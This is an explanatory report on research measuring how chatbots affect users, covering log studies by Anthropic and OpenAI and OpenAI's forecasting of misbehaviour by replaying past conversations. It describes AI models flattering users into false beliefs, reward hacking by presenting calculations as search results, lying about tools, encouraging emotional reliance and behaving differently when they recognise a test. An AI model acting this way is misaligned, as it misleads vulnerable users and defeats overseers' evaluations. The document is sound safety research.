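The evidence for longer periods comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It found that people who kept using the chatbot as a companion tended to have lower well-being, and linked this to their spending less time with other people. This pattern could be expected if chatbots slowly displaced friends, but also if people turned to chatbots after losing friends.

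Only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for those who had dropped out, but any such correction relies on assumptions about them. Of those who replied, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The results held when the researchers left these 108 out, which makes it less likely that the finding merely reflects a difference between people who stopped using chatbots and people who kept using them.

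Researchers who suspected that a year with a companion chatbot was harmful would find it hard to justify randomly assigning people to it. Ethical concerns already make the shorter trials less risky than real use. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. They were right to do so, but it meant the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the pilot had.

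Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare, severe crises. About 340 people used the flattering chatbot, so a crisis that affects 1 user in 10,000 had only about a 3 per cent chance of appearing.

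## What large samples of real conversations show

The records of a popular chatbot include conversations with many people in the kind of severe crisis that a trial would probably miss. They also show what people write when no researcher has given them a topic. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have studied millions of these conversations, mostly by having language models read them.

### Studying conversations without reading them

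Companies have good reasons not to let staff read users' conversations one by one. People tell chatbots private things, reviewers may find some conversations distressing, and there are far too many to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to get around these problems.

Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a language model write a short answer to a question about each one, such as what the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then turns each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together into clusters. Another model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. Clio drops clusters that come from too few people or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still reveals something private. An analyst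 might see one cluster about debugging code and another about interpreting dreams, without having read any of the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To measure a particular risk, researchers add two steps before the clustering. A cheap model screens out conversations unrelated to the risk, and a more capable model, the grader, rates the rest against a written rubric.

Each step can introduce errors. The screening model can discard relevant conversations. The grader can miss sarcasm or slang, or report something the user never wrote. Clustering may put a conversation about both a divorce and a debt into only one group, and a broad cluster title can hide a smaller pattern.

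The privacy rules also remove rare patterns. If one conversation in 50,000 followed a dangerous pattern, a sample of a million would contain about 20 such conversations. A minimum cluster size of 50, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives as an example, would remove them all. *CLIOPATRA* also questions how well Clio protects privacy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that a model had written, each to fit a chosen category. Clio matched 94 per cent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because they aren't written to fit a category.

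Clio is most useful when it finds something nobody was looking for. In one case, it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service. Clio also revealed gaps in the company's filters, which had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and can trace results back to accounts, so its safety staff can see more than the published studies show.

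### What people use chatbots for

Logs can show what share of use takes place in each kind of situation, which tests of the model do not. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. More than 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

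ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still about 48 million a day. The number of messages about people's private lives may be higher, because a message can touch on a relationship and still belong under another heading. A classifier would probably have counted Martin's first request for help wording an email to his sister as writing.

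OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led in the middle of 2026, although images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This increase matters for any harm that builds up with use, but the analysis left out everyone under 18.

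OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It sorts the messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, getting something done or expressing a feeling. These categories do not separate a safe conversation about a family quarrel from a harmful one, so finding the harmful ones requires a different kind of study.

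### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for risky conversations in a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They wanted to measure situational disempowerment, which they defined as the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

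All three could happen to Martin. He might come to believe, wrongly, that his sister had been using him for years. He might accept the chatbot's judgment that she is toxic without considering what he thinks a brother owes a sister. Or he might send her the chatbot's message word for word, then find that it wasn't what he would have wanted to say.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the conversations and kept 110,233, or about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one's potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe.

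Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also found signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

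The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for society and culture and for health and wellness, and below 1 per cent for software development. The 8 per cent is not directly comparable with the 0.076 per cent, because it also includes moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion.

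Software development made up about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations, but programming is a small part of ChatGPT use. Even if the two chatbots were equally risky on every subject, ChatGPT would probably have a higher overall rate because more of its conversations are personal. So the Claude percentages don't apply to ChatGPT, and the researchers expect rates to vary widely between companies.

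In clusters of the riskier conversations, distortions tended to arise from Claude enthusiastically confirming what the user already suspected, and seldom from it inventing false information outright. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. The user then built on the confirmation and came back for more, and most of these conversations escalated. This resembles the loop that Mehta and colleagues measured in the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions. Conversations with potential to distort judgements or actions were steadier, with users returning for a verdict or a script at each new decision.

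The percentages are less precise than they look. To check the grader, Opus 4.5, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for related conditions such as vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. This agreement is respectable, but it does not show how accurate the count of severe cases is. If the grader wrongly marked just 0.5 per cent of the screened conversations as severe, it would add about 550 false cases, nearly half of the 1,140. Fifty conversations are too few to detect an error rate that small.

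Other errors would make the count too low. In a separate check, the screening model threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that the grader would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. The researchers ran this check on conversations that users had rated, of which the screening model removed 78 per cent. It removed 93 per cent of ordinary conversations, so it may have missed a different share of the moderate and severe cases there.

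The grader was supposed to find users who treated the chatbot as an authority over them, but it also mistakenly flagged users who made the chatbot call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture of patterns and do not claim high precision.

### From potential to actual harm

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers compare this to a doctor's power, since a doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands an illness. A bad doctor could do a lot of damage with that power, but most patients are better off for seeing a doctor. Similarly, a chatbot that writes Martin's message for him could distort his actions, but if the message expresses what he really thinks, the chatbot has only saved him some time.

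A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that a distortion had occurred. They looked for users who had adopted a false idea and acted on it, which suggested distorted belief. The clearest sign of distorted action was regret. They searched conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and found signs of distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of all conversations (about 720 in this sample) and of distorted action in 0.018 per cent (about 270).

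Some users had confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, ended relationships or moved house. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. Others had sent a message drafted by Claude to a romantic interest or a relative, and later told Claude that it had gone badly and had not sounded like them. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements in this sample.

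The paper describes these rates as probably a lower bound. The grader can find evidence that a user regrets a message only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it, and many people would just close the app. Someone who has come to believe something false may never find out, and so would have no reason to complain.

This reasoning holds if the signs the grader found are real. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the grader against, so some of the 720 and 270 may be mistakes. The signs are also not proof that Claude caused the harm. A man who files a complaint about imaginary surveillance after weeks of discussing it with a chatbot may have believed in it before he opened the app. The chatbot may have strengthened his belief, or he might have filed the complaint anyway.

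The researchers also found that distortion was more likely when users were vulnerable, dependent on the chatbot, attached to it or inclined to treat it as an authority. This is unsurprising, and it suggests that companies should check such conversations first. But the same grader rated both the distortion and these factors. If a tearful conversation made it rate everything higher, part of the relationship would come from the grading.

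### Users liked the riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern was the same across topics, so it wasn't simply because people prefer some topics, such as relationships, to others, such as debugging code.

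The ratings also differed according to whether users knew that something had gone wrong. Conversations with signs of distorted action, which often included regret, were rated well below average, while those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were rated above average. A company that trained a model on these ratings would teach it to avoid advice that people quickly regret, but would also reward it for leaving them with false beliefs.

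This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But it agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred the flattering chatbot, and it comes from people discussing their own lives without a researcher asking them to.

Instead of training on raw ratings, companies often use a preference model. This is a program that has learned to predict which replies people would prefer, and it scores replies during training. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might tempt a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

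The test used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model tended to score replies that took over the user's judgement higher or lower than other replies, it would pick them more or less often as the sets grew. How often it picked them changed little. So training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, as raw ratings might, but it would not fix the problem either. The conversations were artificial, and the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which could have hidden a modest effect.

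### A rise that is hard to explain

Potential for distortion also seems to have become more common over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The sharpest rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the timing alone doesn't show that the new models caused it.

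The researchers decline to attribute the increase to a fault in a new model, because it was gradual and such a fault should have caused a sudden jump when people started using the model. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed.

Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky. If a new model makes fewer plain mistakes and users file 300 fewer complaints about wrong answers, 50 of the remaining 700 rated conversations are risky. The rate rises from 5 to about 7 per cent, although the number of risky conversations hasn't changed.

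Personal subjects became more common among the rated conversations, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject cannot fully explain the increase. Rerunning the study on ordinary conversations every few months would remove the question of who chooses to leave a rating, but it would not separate a change in the model from a change in its users.

### OpenAI's estimates of people in crisis

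OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of warning sign are among users as well as in conversations. The last column of the table applies the estimates for users to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
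| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

How common a problem looks depends on whether one counts users or messages. The share of ChatGPT users who show signs of emotional attachment is five times the share of messages that do. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they send five times as many, only about one in 25 does. We can't tell from the estimates which is closer to the truth, but someone whose messages mostly show attachment may be in much more trouble than someone whose messages show it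 occasionally.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, mainly because the signs are so rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector finds 95 per cent of these users but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Counting every flag as a case would overestimate the problem about elevenfold. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector, so readers cannot tell how far the true numbers might be from those in the table.

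OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT's replies to such users changed after an update to GPT-5. It reported results from both its difficult test conversations and real use, so readers can compare how much the share of unsatisfactory replies fell in each.

| Subject | Fall on difficult tests | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
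| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted improvement on all three subjects, but they overestimated the improvement in real use for two of them. For suicide, other new safeguards may also have contributed to the improvement in real use. Developers have begun to forecast a new model's failures from logs, partly because difficult tests are a poor guide to how often users get a bad reply.

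The falls in unsatisfactory replies in real use are also relative, so they do not show how often ChatGPT still gave such replies. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so which replies count as unsatisfactory is open to dispute.

### A small group of heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, requests for support, or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Because the researchers linked conversations to user accounts, they could tell whether emotional conversations were spread across many users or concentrated among a few.

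The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, added them to a list of heavy users, and followed them from then on. They compared these heavy users with a random selection of voice users. Heavy users set off every classifier more often, and some more than twice as often.

Heavy users differed even more among themselves. In a group of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority set off most classifiers in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and a few people set off a given classifier in more than half of their conversations.

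The researchers followed these users over about three months to see whether emotional use grows. Most showed no change or a decline, while a small group showed more emotional signs over time. That group deserves attention, but some of it would appear by chance, because habits vary from day to day and, among thousands of people, a few will always seem to be increasing their emotional use. Some of the declines may also be misleading. People joined the list on a day when they had used ChatGPT exceptionally heavily, and many would have returned to their usual habits whatever the chatbot did.

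The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. About 400 respondents held most of their conversations in English, and among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the people the study was about.

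### What the records leave out

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether a change was caused by the chatbot's behaviour or by events in the user's life, because they had no information about users' lives. Anthropic's researchers knew even less about each person, since privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. If Martin asked for advice on 15 evenings over six weeks and started a new chat each time, a study like theirs would treat these as 15 unrelated conversations. The grader might rate each one as mild, and the study would then record no serious case.

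None of these log studies has a comparison group. Some of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania would have had them without ChatGPT, because such symptoms exist in every society. Some may have become worse because of their conversations, and others may have seen a doctor because the chatbot urged them to. The count would be the same whether the conversations harmed these users, helped them or had no effect.

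An experiment on ordinary users could separate these possibilities, but Phang and colleagues believed that people should agree before anyone experiments on their emotional well-being, so they paired their analysis with the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. In both studies, the heaviest users showed the most signs of dependence. The matching results make this pattern more credible, but they don't show what causes it, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily in either study.

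The companies that hold the records also decide which conversations to study and what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives developers a reason to keep usage data private, even when releasing it would serve the public. Both Claude studies took their published figures from Anthropic's own consumer app. Those figures would exclude a companion app that another company built on Claude, even though its users might be lonelier than most.

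Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the instructions they gave their graders, so another developer could use them on its own logs and report comparable figures. Outside researchers can use them on conversations that users have donated or on public collections such as WildChat, but they would need access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs to check the 0.076 per cent or the 0.15 per cent.

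## Predicting a new model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

Usage logs record how models behaved after release. A developer deciding whether to release a new model can replay logged conversations with it to get a rough idea of how it would have answered the same people. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on the company's GPT-5 series.

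### From an old conversation to a forecast

One of the faults they tried to predict was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Suppose Martin asks how much he would get from the sale of his mother's flat after the agent's fee. The model does the sum in the browser tool and presents the answer as a search result. The figure may be right, but Martin wrongly believes it came from a source. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted.

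To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this, the researchers followed five steps:

1. They drew conversations at random from people's recent use of GPT-5.2, the previous model, and cut each one off at a user's message, removing everything after it.
2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. They ran an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
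4. They fixed the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the replies. It marked 1.7 replies per 100,000 as calculator hacking, and this became the forecast.
5. After the release, they graded a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way. The rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

The forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for any behaviour in GPT-5.4, and chance cannot explain it. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so the forecast rested on three or four replies that showed the behaviour. At the rate they later observed, there should have been about 70.

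Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader missed half of all cases both times, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate was twice as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as lying about the result of a web search. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour before seeing the outcomes, and applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

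The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual hard-prompt tests, which reuse real prompts that earlier models answered badly. These tests cover nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons across three changes of model. In 13 of these, the behaviour's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

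Extremist content accounts for part of the gap between 92 and 54 per cent. It was the subject of three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model had a perfect score on it in that test, so the only possible prediction was no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Extremist replies were also so rare that the fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000, amounts to two or three replies in samples of this size.

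A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even if its estimates are too low, because the prediction compares one simulated rate with another. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rate also rose, though both simulated figures were too low.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and across 60 of them the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others in every model, so even a forecast that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model should correlate well. A better test is whether the simulation is more accurate than that forecast. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, as cases per 100,000 replies.

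| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
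| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have missed that rise. For calculator hacking, the simulation's prediction was 21 times too low, while the previous model's rate would have been about three times too low.

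To combine all 20 results, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* bad replies among *N*, the penalty per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower penalty is better. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of last time's rate. The researchers had predicted that it would be lower, and their test gave no support for this (p = 0.66).

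That result could easily have been reversed, because common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, the first row of the table. The simulation would have done better than assuming no change if fabricated facts had been excluded, but still slightly worse if calculator hacking had been excluded instead. The study therefore doesn't establish that the simulation is either better or worse overall than assuming no change.

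Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the behaviours that mattered most. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed.

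The forecasts were also poor for encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, two behaviours that matter a great deal to vulnerable users. The simulation predicted that both would be slightly less common than with GPT-5.2, but both became more common. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became two and a half times as common. The rise in replies that reinforced delusions may be due to chance, because the GPT-5.2 rate amounts to only about seven replies.

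Some of this forecasting took place after release. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account from June, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

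The revision affected the comparison with hard prompts. The simulation's advantage could have been chance on the original forecasts (p = 0.13) but was much clearer on the revised ones (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which weakened the result (p = 0.047). They report all three versions and do not treat the last as confirmed.

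### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until people had used GPT-5.4, then had it answer again in those same conversations. Because the conversations were the same, any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated conditions. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old and new conversations to isolate the effect of the conversations.

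The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, and they say they have fixed it. They estimate that if the simulated conditions had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, but they made the estimate after the fact, and only another blind forecast can show whether the fix worked.

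Comparing the old and new conversations also gives some evidence of how much users adapt to a new model. The new conversations took place one to three weeks after GPT-5.4's release, so they include users' early reactions to it. Those reactions made the forecasts wrong by no more than a factor of about 2.5, whereas in the picture experiment by Jahani and colleagues, about half of the improvement came from people changing their prompts. Three weeks is a short time, though, and a model with striking new abilities might change people's habits more.

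While a single model was in use, the observed rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which may be closer to those the new model will have.

Tool use poses a more basic difficulty, because what a model does next depends on what a web search returns or which files a coding agent finds. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

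They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. However, coding by employees is very different from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that a simulated browser would have predicted the rise in calculator hacking.

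The method seems better at discovering calculator hacking than at counting it. When the researchers simulated the earlier release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, which OpenAI had not been tracking at the time. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, any new kind was probably no more common than about 3 in 100,000.

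The audit looked only for misalignment, and none of the 20 behaviours it tracked is ordinary flattery, so it is unclear whether the method in this form would have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Developers could easily add a sycophancy grader, since they already have the replies.

### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and decided whether it came from a test or from real use. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for reasoning about oversight, known as metagaming.

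| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is being tested for alignment | 1.20 to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84 to 76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. According to OpenAI, the detector labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

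The traditional tests in this comparison were easily recognisable tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems and artificial scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. Obvious clues in the detector's reasoning included exam-style questions and a request to produce a file called "solution.py". None of these tests resembled Martin asking about his sister. OpenAI also acknowledges that many of its usual tests use real prompts and so avoid this problem. The figure of nearly 100 per cent is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would recognise a test of emotional reliance.

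Researchers from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute have found models less certain about which conversations are tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a varied collection of test and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also examined an earlier version of OpenAI's replay method. Every model that judged the conversations found those written by Claude models more like real use. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect, probably because the rest of the conversation keeps the original model's style.

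This is a minor worry when OpenAI replays GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4, since the two models are closely related. It matters more when an outsider tests one company's model on conversations with another company's model.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link statements about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how it responded to harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on behaviour. The distortion probably varies in size between models and tests. Some evaluators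 still take it very seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

### A version for outsiders

Because only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

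On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to choose between two similar models.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours grew from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference may be due to chance.

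Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe WildChat's shortcomings in more detail in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. Replaying WildChat conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour.

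The collection is also limited for studying personal advice because people are less likely to discuss a suicide attempt or a family quarrel when they know that strangers will read their chats. It is also very unlikely to contain a six-week conversation like Martin's.

OpenAI's check on WildChat may also overstate how well the method would work for outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with all of ChatGPT's safeguards, which outsiders cannot reproduce when they query a model directly. Someone auditing a companion app would have to guess what its filters and system prompt do.

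Sheahan and Carroll also tried the method on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that looks for serious misalignment in artificial conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of the models in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

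The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour OpenAI's products when judging them. They repeated the ranking with a different judge, o3, and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

No group outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasts. OpenAI chose the behaviours, built the simulation, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes. It published its failures as well as its successes, which makes its account more credible, but outsiders cannot recalculate the rates because they cannot see the conversations. Li and colleagues tested only evaluation awareness. Another developer, Reflection, concludes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness did not "blatantly" undermine its test results. The most useful replication would be for a developer such as Anthropic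 or Google to make blind forecasts from its own traffic.

### Outside the simulation

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur more than 12,000 times daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could look for rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. If 1 per cent of conversations involve a crisis, for example, a developer could draw half of the sample from them and count each reply from them as one-fiftieth of a reply. The sample would include many more crises without inflating the estimated failure rate. This works only for risks the developer already knows how to look for.

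Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that only the new model has. If the new model can make phone calls, for example, conversations with the previous one won't include requests to call a relative. The researchers warn that their results do not show that the method works when models' abilities change suddenly.

Even among existing conversations, the study excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Some of these, such as companion apps, may be riskier than average, and people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is painful. The study also covers only the Thinking models, but the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026 was an Instant model.

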